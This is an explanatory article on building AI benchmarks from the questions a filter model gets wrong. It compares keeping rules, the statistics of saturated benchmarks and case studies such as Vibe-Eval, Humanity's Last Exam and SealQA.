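# Building AI benchmarks from a model's own failures

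## How a test is built from the questions a model gets wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to decide what to deploy or regulate. A builder usually begins with a subject, such as chart reading or medical knowledge, and writes or gathers questions on it. Some builders then give the questions to a model, drop the ones it answers correctly and publish the rest. The model often comes from the same organisation that builds the benchmark.

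### Questions, answer keys and scores

SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to compare each response with the reference answer and label it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that gives the right name and adds a wrong one counts as incorrect, even if it hedges. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the model's label on two.

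Longer answers can't be graded just by matching a name. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes the usual solution, which is to grade with a rubric that sets explicit criteria for each scoring level.

A score is normally the share of questions that the model answers correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways people read this number. They can take it as performance on exactly these questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Most readers care about the wider population, so how the builder picked the questions matters a good deal to them.

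### Why an easy test stops working

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest observed. The paper reports high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 text benchmarks examined.

The arithmetic is simple. If two models score s₁ and s₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(s₁(1−s₁)/n + s₂(1−s₂)/n), and a gap smaller than about twice that figure could easily be chance. On 1,000 questions, models at 97% and 98% would need to differ by about 1.4 points, and they differ by one. Chance variation is actually larger in the middle of the scale, around 4.4 points for two models near 50%. But models in the middle can differ by ten or twenty points, and two models above 97% can never differ by more than three. (Akhtar and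 colleagues put the square root of n in place of n, so that huge test sets do not dominate their index. That widens the margin further.)

A builder can restore the lost precision by adding questions, but it may take many more of them. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, compare a rise from 80% to 81% with a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes 5% of the remaining errors. A few thousand questions are usually enough to detect the first rise, but the second takes about a hundred times as many. Using harder questions is more efficient because it restores headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest score possible. But if the questions are so hard that every model scores near zero, the test again can't distinguish between models.

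The builder needs questions that are hard for current models. People are not especially good at guessing which questions those are, so the builder runs a model on the questions to find out which ones it gets wrong.

### The procedure, with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a laboratory wants a test of chart reading. Its staff write 1,000 prompts, each with a picture of a chart, a question and a reference answer. These form the candidate pool, which is all the questions written or gathered before any are removed. The staff then run a filter model, whose wrong answers determine which questions stay. If the laboratory made that model itself, this is an own-model filter. The model attempts every prompt once, and a grader compares its responses with the reference answers, marking 710 right and 290 wrong.

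The laboratory sets aside the 710 questions marked right. Reviewers go through the 290 marked wrong by hand and remove 40 because the answer key is wrong, the question has two defensible answers, or the grader misread a good response. The remaining 250 questions are the failure-mined set. The laboratory then freezes the wording, pictures, answer key and grading instructions so that next year's models get the same test.

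The hand check matters because the filter cannot distinguish a hard question from a broken one. *ARCH-B* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, notes that a question every screening model misses may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid. Wei and colleagues had a second person answer each SimpleQA question without seeing the first person's answer, and dropped the question if the two disagreed. They then gave 1,000 of the remaining questions to a third person and estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the set was still faulty.

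Sometimes the answer key is still provisional when the questions are filtered. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a group of factuality tests from Google, includes a test of factual recall whose first answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool. The builders kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported Gemini's answer, and then ran the filter models. At that stage, a model's answer counted as wrong if it didn't match Gemini's. Three human annotators later checked each remaining question and answer, corrected some and threw out others.

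### Filtering a pool, or writing until the model fails

The chart example starts from a finished pool of questions. In the other method, a person writes questions and tries them on a live model until it gets one wrong. SimpleQA's question writers saw responses from four OpenAI models as they worked, and had to start a new question if none of the responses was incorrect. The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses both methods. For one part, people wrote questions and confirmed that Gemini 1.5, Google's public model at the time, could not solve them even with search. For another, Gemini wrote questions from groups of Wikipedia pages, and the builders discarded any that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search tools.

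Bowman and Dahl call both methods adversarial filtering, by which they mean building a dataset from the candidates that one or more models get wrong. The well-known language datasets ANLI and HellaSwag are both examples. People wrote ANLI's items to fool live models, while HellaSwag's builders filtered its items by machine.

After filtering a fixed pool, the builder still has the full set of questions. They can report what fraction passed the filter and draw an unselected control set from the same pool, chosen without regard to any model's answers. With live writing, the drafts that the model solved tend to be lost unless someone saves them. The writer also learns what the model gets wrong. After twenty drafts, they may have noticed that it misreads stacked bars, and most of the next twenty will then use stacked bars. A writer can also produce failures just by persisting. If the model solves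 a certain kind of question nine times in ten, a writer who keeps producing that kind will find that it fails about one in ten.

### The keeping rules

Solve probability is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly on one fresh attempt. A model's answers often vary between attempts, so a question is rarely just "solved" or "unsolved". Suppose the filter model solves 700 of the 1,000 chart prompts 90% of the time, another 160 half the time, and the remaining 140 never. Four common rules would keep the following numbers of prompts, on average and before any hand check.

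| Rule: keep the question if | From the 700 (90%) | From the 160 (50%) | From the 140 (0%) | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one attempt is wrong | 70 | 80 | 140 | 290 |
| any of four attempts is wrong | 241 | 150 | 140 | 531 |
| all four attempts are wrong | 0 | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| at least three of four models are wrong | 3 | 50 | 140 | 193 |

The bottom row assumes four models with identical solve probabilities and unrelated mistakes. Real models share many of their mistakes, so actual counts will differ.

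Keeping a question after a single failure takes the fewest model runs. Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024), in *Vibe-Eval*, used this rule for the hard part of a benchmark at the AI company Reka. In the chart example, about a quarter of the questions it keeps, 70 in all, are ones the model normally gets right.

Keeping a question when any of several attempts is wrong is looser still. Nearly half of the 531 questions kept this way are easy ones, because the model has four chances to get each one wrong. SimpleQA used this kind of rule, but its four responses came from different models, which for most of the project were GPT-4 versions from various dates. Towards the end, the team replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and the test useful for measuring smaller models. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, also uses this kind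 of rule, dropping a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly. Open-ended answers have no plain right or wrong, so it grades them from 1 to 5 and drops the question if both models score above 3.

Requiring every attempt to be wrong removes almost every question the model can sometimes answer, leaving a mixture of very hard questions and defective ones. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps only questions that none of five models answered correctly. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, passed 68,214 questions through four models in sequence, removing at each stage whatever the model got right. This left 3,466 questions, about 5%. Running all four models on every question and keeping those that all four got wrong would give the same result, but in sequence the later models have fewer questions to attempt.

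Selecting questions by how many of several models get them wrong falls in between, as in *ARCH-B*, which generated 2,200 questions and ran four models on them. All four models missed 147 questions, exactly three missed 256, and exactly two missed 610. *ARCH-B* sent all 1,013 to manual review because its rule required at least half of the models to be wrong. A strict majority rule (at least three wrong) would have sent 403, and requiring all four to be wrong would have sent only 147. The models split evenly on about 60% of the questions under review, and these help distinguish the four models, unlike questions that all of them missed.

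A question with a wrong answer key passes all of these rules almost every time, because the grader marks the correct response as an error. A stricter rule doesn't filter out such questions.

### Where "hard negative" comes from

The vocabulary is older than language models. In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) built a program that moves a small window across a photograph and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. To train it, they needed examples of faces and non-faces. They had a modest collection of face photographs, but any image patch without a face counts as a non-face, and no computer of the time could store all of those.

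Their answer was a loop they called "boot-strap":

1. Start with a small set of non-faces.
2. Train the detector on the current examples.
3. Run it on random images, collect every patch that it wrongly accepts as a face, and add those patches to the training set as non-faces.
4. Go back to step 2.

Image patches that the detector mistakes for faces show where it is going wrong, whereas training it on a patch of plain sky, which it already rejects, would improve it little. The final classifier was trained on 47,316 patches, of which 4,150 were faces.

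Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, soon used the same loop to train a neural network. In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used a shorter version to detect pedestrians. They trained a preliminary detector, searched photographs without people for its false alarms, and trained again with those included. The need has grown since. According to *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), background windows in modern datasets can outnumber objects by a million or even ten million to one, and the easy ones would dominate the training.

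*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio with introducing bootstrapping, and *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020) notes that the technique was later renamed hard negative mining. A hard negative was originally a training example that a detector wrongly accepted. Padlewski and colleagues use the phrase more loosely when they write of "mining hard negatives from our own model's failure". They mean prompts that their model could not answer, which they put into a test.

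### From correcting a model to judging it

Sung and Poggio used the patches their detector got wrong to train it, not to test it. They tested it on two separate sets of images, neither of which contained any face from the training data. On 301 good-quality portraits, it found 96.3% of the faces and raised three false alarms. On a more varied set of 23 pictures, some of them newspaper scans, it found 79.9% of the 149 faces and raised five false alarms.

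A benchmark builder who mines failures uses the model's mistakes as test questions and leaves the model unchanged. Chance mistakes matter more in a test than in training. When a detector accepts an image patch by chance, the patch becomes one more training example among thousands and does little harm. But an easy chart question that the filter model misses by chance stays in the test and affects every later model's score.

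The filter model's own score also loses its ordinary meaning. In the chart example, the model answered 71% of the pool correctly but none of the 290 kept questions, because the filter kept only questions it had got wrong. Bowman and Dahl remark in a footnote that one could test any imperfect model on a benchmark made entirely of its own errors. In NIST's terms, the zero is a benchmark accuracy that is almost no evidence of generalized accuracy on charts. To get a usable score, the builder needs a fresh re-run, in which the filter model attempts the kept questions again. The new score will usually be above zero because some of the recorded failures were bad luck.

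Researchers disagree about whether to select questions by model failure and, if so, which models to use. Padlewski and colleagues filter with their own model, whose version they control and whose failures they most want to understand. *The FACTS Leaderboard* filters its recall test with five outside models whose weights anyone can download, to keep the choice of questions separate from the commercial models that the test compares. Bowman and Dahl would not select questions by failure, and would seek difficulty through better question design, more reliable labels and larger test sets.

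## The case for filtering with one's own model

Reka trains multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In 2024, its staff were adding questions to an internal test when they found that Reka Core, the company's best model, and OpenAI's GPT-4V could already solve most of the new questions. Padlewski and colleagues explain that a few unsolvable prompts then accounted for most of the remaining difference between the top models. They began writing prompts that Core got wrong, and released the result as Vibe-Eval.

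Reka says it chose Core as the filter because Core was among the best multimodal models of the time and Reka had full control over it, including its version. By studying Core's failures, Reka would also learn most about the model it "selfishly" cared about most. And it could keep adding harder prompts as Core improved.

A developer has good reasons to filter with its own model. To learn whether its next model fixes the current one's faults, it needs a collection of those faults. A rival model's mistakes are a poor substitute because the developer's own model may not make them.

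### How Reka wrote and graded the prompts

Vibe-Eval has 269 prompts, each with an image, a question or task, and a reference answer written by a person. Of these, 169 form the normal set and 100 the hard set. For both sets, the writers had to ask something with an objectively correct answer, ideally one that an expert could give within a minute. For the hard set, they also had to write prompts that Core answered partly or wholly wrong, so they wrote until the model failed instead of filtering a finished pool.

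One hard prompt shows a page from a climbing guidebook and asks which route reaches the highest point. Core, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude Opus all named the wrong route. None of them used the list on the left of the page as the key to the diagram on the right.

Reka's staff wrote all the prompts. In the company's announcement, Padlewski and colleagues argue that ordinary annotators don't know what the best models can do, so they struggle to write questions that are hard for those models. The staff set no quotas by topic, since they wanted the mix of hard prompts to emerge naturally. Every prompt went through two rounds of independent review. The reviewers tried to keep only prompts whose answers a grader could check without seeing the image.

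Core helped to select the hard prompts, was tested on them and also graded the responses. It received the question, a model's response and the reference answer, and rated the response from 1 to 5, with partial credit for correct steps. The researchers ran it three times on each response and averaged the ratings.

Reka compared Core's grading with human judgments. On the hard set, Core and people agreed on which of two responses was better 97.2% of the time. But that figure leaves out ties, and Core's ratings tied in about 81% of the hard comparisons. Core also graded more generously than people did, especially on hard prompts.

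### Too easy, useful and too hard

Padlewski and colleagues classify benchmarks in a diagram by the score a frontier model gets. In the "Oversaturated Zone", scores are close to the maximum. At the other end, every model scores near zero. In the "Goldilocks Zone" between them, frontier models have some success but remain far below people. The researchers consider benchmarks in this zone the most informative.

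The first batch of Vibe-Eval questions was slightly too easy, and filtering with Core was a way to bring the test to a moderate difficulty. A developer that can run its model on every draft prompt can see immediately whether the prompt is hard enough.

The rule can overshoot, though. It requires Core to fail, but does not require any other model to succeed. More than half of the hard prompts defeated every frontier model that Reka tested, so these prompts could separate those models only through partial credit. (Some of them had correct answers from much smaller models.)

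### What happened to Reka Core's score

Reka tested 13 models. The table shows the results for seven of them, along with human judges' ratings on the same two sets.

| Model | Normal score | Hard score | Drop in points | Human rating, normal | Human rating, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 11.8 | 1356 | 1207 |
| GPT-4V | 64.9 | 46.0 | 18.9 | 1277 | 1224 |
| Reka Core | 62.8 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 1168 | 1009 |
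| Claude Opus | 59.2 | 41.8 | 17.4 | 1117 | 1134 |
| Reka Flash | 59.9 | 39.2 | 20.7 | 1163 | 1080 |
| Claude Sonnet | 59.5 | 39.7 | 19.8 | 1060 | 1051 |
| Reka Edge | 53.1 | 32.2 | 20.9 | 988 | 987 |

Padlewski and colleagues publish only the scores, so the drops here are one column minus the other. Core drops by 24.6 points, the most of all 13 models, and goes from third place to eighth. Its main rivals, Gemini Pro 1.5, GPT-4V and Claude Opus, drop by 16.0 points on average, about two-thirds as much, so the prompts that Reka wrote against its own model were hard for them too. The remaining 8.6 points are a rough estimate of how much Core lost because it was the filter.

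It is rough because the subtraction cannot separate several possible causes. Core may have been worse than its rivals at difficult image questions, whoever wrote them. To check this, Reka would have needed a second set of equally hard prompts, written without regard to Core's answers.

Reka's other two models, Edge and Flash, further complicate the comparison because they have the next largest drops, although neither was the filter. They may share Core's weak points because the same company trained them, or Reka's models may all have been relatively weak on hard prompts. Core's grading could also have shifted some scores more than others.

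Eighth place is also an uncertain result. The models ranked fourth to eighth on the hard set are within 1.7 points of each other, and the set has only 100 prompts. If each prompt were graded right or wrong, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about five points. Partial credit probably reduces that, but hardly enough to rank these five models reliably.

The human ratings rule out one explanation. A data annotation company collected about 20,000 comparisons between pairs of responses, and Reka turned these into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In these ratings Core is third on the normal set and seventh on the hard set, so it falls even when it is not the grader. On the usual Elo scale, people with a clear preference would choose Core's response over Claude Opus's about 57% of the time on normal prompts, but only 33% of the time on hard ones. (The paper's text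 and its ratings disagree about whether people preferred Gemini or GPT-4V on the hard prompts, which makes no difference to Core.)

Padlewski and colleagues expected this. They warn in a footnote that Core's hard score will be "artificially low", and in their announcement they attribute the anomaly to how Reka sourced the prompts.

The low score is also an argument for the method. People have reason to suspect a company that writes its own test, since it could pick questions its model answers well. Filtering with its own model lowers that model's score instead. Reka published a hard set on which Reka Flash, its second-best model, scored higher than its flagship.

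But this protection applies only to the model that did the filtering. If Reka later ran a new version of Core on the same prompts, the old version's score would be artificially low, and the improvement would look larger than it was. A company that reports such an improvement should re-run the old model and report its new score, along with results on questions that were not chosen because the old model failed them.

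### Making whole tasks harder

Google DeepMind used a variant of the method for BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025). The best models were scoring almost perfectly on many of the reasoning tasks in an earlier benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. According to the *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, the new version replaces each old task with a harder one that tests a similar ability. Its 23 tasks cover subjects such as spatial reasoning, logic puzzles and humour. The builders made each task harder until two of Google's own models both scored below 70% on it.

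This rule selects whole tasks, whereas Reka's selected individual prompts. A model's accuracy on a task is an average over many questions, so a few unlucky answers have little effect on which tasks the builder keeps. The filter models can also answer up to 70% of a task's questions correctly, so the benchmark is not made entirely of their errors.

The builder still has to decide how closely to study the filter models. It may find from their working that a task is easy only because of an unintended shortcut, and removing the shortcut makes the task a better test for every model. But if the builder also blocks each method its own models happen to use, the task becomes harder for those models in particular and may be easier for models that work differently.

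The tasks were hard for the other models tested. At publication, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8%, and the best model specialised for reasoning scored 44.8%. These scores are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's worst tasks. A model with 80% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 45% but a harmonic mean of only about 18%. The 70% limit applied to each task separately, so the scores can't be compared directly with it. They are also well out of date, since LLM Stats now lists 74.4% for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

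OpenAI has used its own models to filter individual questions in several benchmarks, including IndQA, FrontierScience and BrowseComp. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require long web searches. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers checked that leading models, including OpenAI's own deep research agent, failed each question. They also used two checks that do not depend on any one model's weaknesses. They confirmed that five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and they made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes.

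HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test for clinical work, uses a softer rule. According to its abstract, as reproduced on the aggregator site Wizwand, OpenAI chose examples partly because they were hard for its current models, so that the test could keep measuring progress. Examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool of 15,079 candidates. This gives the benchmark more hard questions while keeping some that OpenAI's models can answer.

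### Control over the version

A builder that filters with another company's model has to know which version it is using. Companies often offer both an alias and a name for a fixed version. OpenAI can redirect the alias "gpt-4o" to a newer version, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can change without notice. A builder that runs half the candidate pool through an alias in March and the other half in June may have used two different filters.

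The differences can be large. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cites a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Results from the June 2023 versions differed by up to 60% from those of the versions released three months earlier. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), researchers tested GPT models over 18 months on the same task of predicting an electronic property of materials. Performance varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5.

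A provider can also retire an outside model. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) repeated part of its experiment with different prompts but had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro Preview because Google had retired it.

Some evidence also suggests that the risk is smaller than these examples imply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve their models. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first tokens (words or parts of words). In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. They found 37 suspected changes across all the companies, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

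Of those 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many people rent from hosting companies. When the researchers asked some of the hosts what had happened, two declined to give details, and one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could alter which questions a filter keeps.

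A builder can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that such a version is fixed by definition, and the recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* gets its fixed filter this way. Version control is therefore a good argument for using one's own model instead of a rented one, but a much weaker argument for using it instead of a downloaded one. Reka's fixed model was also close to the frontier, which matters to a developer whenever the models it can download are noticeably weaker than its own.

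Control over a version is also of little use to anyone else unless the builder records which version it used. Padlewski and colleagues name the version of Core that they used as grader and test-taker, reka-core-20240415, but they date the runs that selected the prompts only as "at the time of collection". Even if outsiders knew the exact version, they could repeat the filtering only while Reka kept it available.

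### Repeatable runs

A model with fixed weights can still give different answers to the same question. Models usually choose each token partly at random. Users can often turn this off, but Chauvin and colleagues explain that small differences remain. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A developer can control the batches and the hardware, which a customer generally can't, so the developer can more easily run each question many times under the same conditions and estimate its solve probability.

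Settings can cause a more serious error. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 11 hosted models on the same prompt, first with a tight limit on output length and then with a generous one. Eight failed under the tight limit but returned a properly formatted answer under the generous one. Most of the eight had used up the space on reasoning before they reached an answer. A filter that didn't check for this would count eight failures and might keep an easy question.

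A developer is less likely to make this mistake with its own model, because it knows how much space the model needs and can read the complete log. Builders who use outside models can partly protect themselves by following the paper's advice to save every raw output and date every measurement.

### Cost and unreleased models

Using one's own model avoids paying another company, though it still takes computing time. The saving is small for short questions. Suppose each of the 1,000 chart prompts uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues quote, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one pass would cost $13.50, and 100 attempts at every prompt would cost $1,350.

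The cost matters more for long tasks. If an AI agent produced a million tokens of output on each of 1,000 tasks, a single pass would cost $12,000 at the same prices, and estimating solve probabilities would take many passes. A developer with spare computing capacity can run these passes more cheaply with its own model. Its staff can also try hundreds of drafts on the model without hitting another company's usage limits.

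Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. An outside builder has to filter with models that are already public, and a new one may solve many of the kept questions soon after the benchmark comes out. A developer can filter with the model it is about to release, so that the test is still hard for that model on the day it is launched. The developer also doesn't have to send unpublished questions to another company's servers, where they could end up in training data. (A downloaded model has that last advantage too.)

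### Testing the next version

A model's failures may be most useful to its developer after the benchmark is finished. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It distinguishes tests of new capabilities, on which a model should do badly at first, from regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. Once a model passes nearly all of a capability test, the team can use that test as a regression test for every later version.

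In the chart example, the laboratory kept 250 questions. If its next model reliably solves 150 of them, those can become regression questions, while the other 100 still test what the model can't do. Staff can read the failed responses and look for errors such as a misread axis or wrong arithmetic. Because they also have access to the training data, they may be able to find the cause.

The 710 questions that the filter removed are also useful here. The current model got them right, so a laboratory can use them to check whether the next version has lost any abilities. If it keeps only the failures, it could miss such a loss. Anthropic similarly warns, from its work on web search, that a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own tests included questions that the model should answer without searching.

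Reka's third reason, that it could keep extending the set, depends on the company continuing the work. In an interview with its investor Radical Ventures, Reka's team described internal tests that grew every day as staff found new failures or learned what customers needed. The team also expected to release an updated Vibe-Eval when frontier models next improved. LLM Stats lists a top score of 67.2% on the original benchmark by Padlewski and colleagues, from a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leader in 2024 scored 60.4%.

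*Introducing Research-Eval* (2025) describes how Reka built a benchmark for models that search the web, and it lists no step that removes questions because Reka's own model could answer them. Staff wrote 606 questions and collected 29 answers to each from a mixture of Reka's systems and other companies'. Two people judged every answer. Reka then removed questions that were invalid, that produced too much disagreement, or on which AI graders gave inconsistent marks. Frontier models scored between 26.7% and 59.1% on the remaining 374 questions.

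## The case for filtering with several models or with outside models

When Reka filtered its hard prompts with Core, Core's score fell further than any other model's. Reka accepted this because it mainly wanted to study Core. The effect matters more when readers use a test to compare companies, because the filter model starts at a disadvantage. For this reason, some builders who agree that failures are a good way to find hard questions don't want to filter with only one of the compared models.

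A builder can avoid putting a single ranked model at a disadvantage in two ways. It can run models from several companies and keep the questions they all get wrong, so that the filtering lowers all of their scores. Or it can filter with models it doesn't intend to rank, so that the filtering doesn't directly lower any ranked model's score. Many builders have to use outside models anyway, because universities and nonprofits rarely have a strong model of their own.

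### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, organised the project. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship.

Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on a panel of models. Questions without images went to six models: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Questions with images went to only four, since o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images. GPT-4o compared the responses with the contributor's answer.

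If a question asked for an exact answer, such as a number or a name, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model was allowed to be right, in case of a lucky guess. If six models guess blindly among five options, all six will be wrong only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so the stricter rule would reject about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions that no model understands. Allowing one correct answer would keep 66% of them.

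Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model check and went to human reviewers. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options. The contributors wrote questions live, as Reka's staff did, but had to beat several models at once.

### Why the scores were above zero

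The rule might suggest that the panel would score almost nothing on the finished exam. In fact its members scored between 2.7% and 8.0%.

| Model | On the panel? | Score at launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5 |
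| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4 |

The two reasons Phan and colleagues give are that some of the recorded failures were bad luck and that a model can always guess on multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. These questions have at least five options each, so random guessing on them would earn at most 4.8 percentage points on average.

Four of the eight models scored less than 4.8%. A model can do worse than blind guessing when a wrong option looks attractive, and a filter tends to keep such questions. The organisers could have rerun the models and removed any questions the models now solved, but they decided to keep those questions. They warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

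Scores have risen a great deal since. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record in February 2026 with 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later set a record of 53% in a run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests, and the firm's current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

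### Filters that nobody ranks

Google's test of factual recall, FACTS Parametric, uses outside models as the filter instead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* used five open-weight models so that the selection of questions would not depend on the models being ranked. The test's 2,104 questions reflect things that many users want to know, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Both the filter models and the ranked models had to answer from memory, without a search tool.

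The leaderboard ranks 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All are proprietary, so none can have been used as a filter. Their scores on the recall test range from about 16% for Grok 4 Fast to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, with margins of error of around two points. This spread is much more useful than the one on Humanity's Last Exam at launch, when six of the eight models scored below 9% and a seventh, DeepSeek-R1, scored 8.5% on the text questions alone.

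But the best model could already answer three-quarters of the questions when the test came out. A builder that filters with models weaker than the ones it ranks gets an easier test and may have to replace it sooner.

The benchmark is also not fully independent of the models it ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers, so the pool left out questions it couldn't answer even with search. No other company's model had the same influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses. The builders checked the grading against a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same, but they report no similar check on the choice of questions. Gemini models hold the top two places on the recall test, though that may be because they recall more facts.

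The search test in the same suite has no such separation. As a last step, its builders removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. That model finished last of the 15 on the search test and ninth on the recall test. The two tests measure different skills, so the filter may not explain the lower rank.

### Four filters that acted mostly as one

*KMMMU* took its questions from Korean civil service exams, technical qualifications and academic competitions. It filtered them with four models from three developers, and none of the four is among the 26 models it compares. The four models removed very different numbers of questions.

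| Filter model | Questions attempted | Answered correctly | Share correct | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 27% | 49,905 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 17% | 41,515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 44% | 23,147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 85% | 3,466 |

Running the models in sequence took about 183,000 attempts, a third fewer than running all four on every question.

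KMMMU's final stage had by far the largest effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 85% of the questions that the other three models had missed, and without it the benchmark would have been almost seven times as large. When a question must defeat every model on a panel, the strongest model can account for most of the removals, because it solves most of what the weaker ones solve and a lot more. Although KMMMU used four filters, its selection of questions mostly reflects what Gemini 2.5 Flash could not solve. A builder who wants to spread the disadvantage of filtering across several companies' models needs models of similar strength.

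The builders also made a harder subset, KMMMU-Adv, from the 627 questions that three more models all got wrong: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. To save money, they tested the leading proprietary models only on this subset. They describe it as a stress test relative to those three models rather than a neutral measure of difficulty.

### SealQA and repeated attempts

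Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition for failure in *SEALQA*, revising each question until several models failed it repeatedly. SealQA tests models on factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Six researchers spent eight months on it, and each question took more than an hour on average.

For the core set of 111 questions, called SEAL-0, the filters were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The researchers tried each question with and without search and kept it only if every model failed across 10 to 15 attempts. Repeated attempts remove most of the questions that a model would miss on a single attempt only through bad luck. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question will fail ten times in a row only 3% of the time, but a model with a 10% chance will do so 35% of the time, so a few questions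 that the models can occasionally answer may remain.

All five filter models scored 0.0% on SEAL-0, with or without search. Among the other models tested before release, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 14.4%. GPT-5 reached 43.2% with search after the questions were public. Pham and colleagues caution that GPT-5 may have seen the questions in training or found them online while searching.

Because the strict rule produces five scores of zero, SEAL-0 can't be used to distinguish GPT-4.1 from Llama 4 Scout, even though GPT-4.1 is the better model. The researchers also released a larger set, SEAL-Hard, which adds 143 difficult questions that had not met the threshold. On its 254 questions, GPT-4.1 scores 20.5% with search, GPT-4o 15.0% and Llama 4 Scout 5.9%. Since GPT-4.1 solves none of the core 111, it must solve about 36% of the added ones.

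### What a panel takes out of the test

A small calculation shows the same thing more generally. Suppose four laboratories each have a model that solves 710 of the 1,000 chart prompts. All four models miss the same 140 prompts. Each also misses another 150 that the other three solve, because it has its own weak point, such as stacked bars or logarithmic scales. All four solve the remaining 260. For simplicity, assume each model either always solves a prompt or never does.

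| Keep the prompt if | Prompts kept | Laboratory A's score | Scores of B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model fails | 290 | 0% | 52% each |
| all four models fail | 140 | 0% | 0% each |
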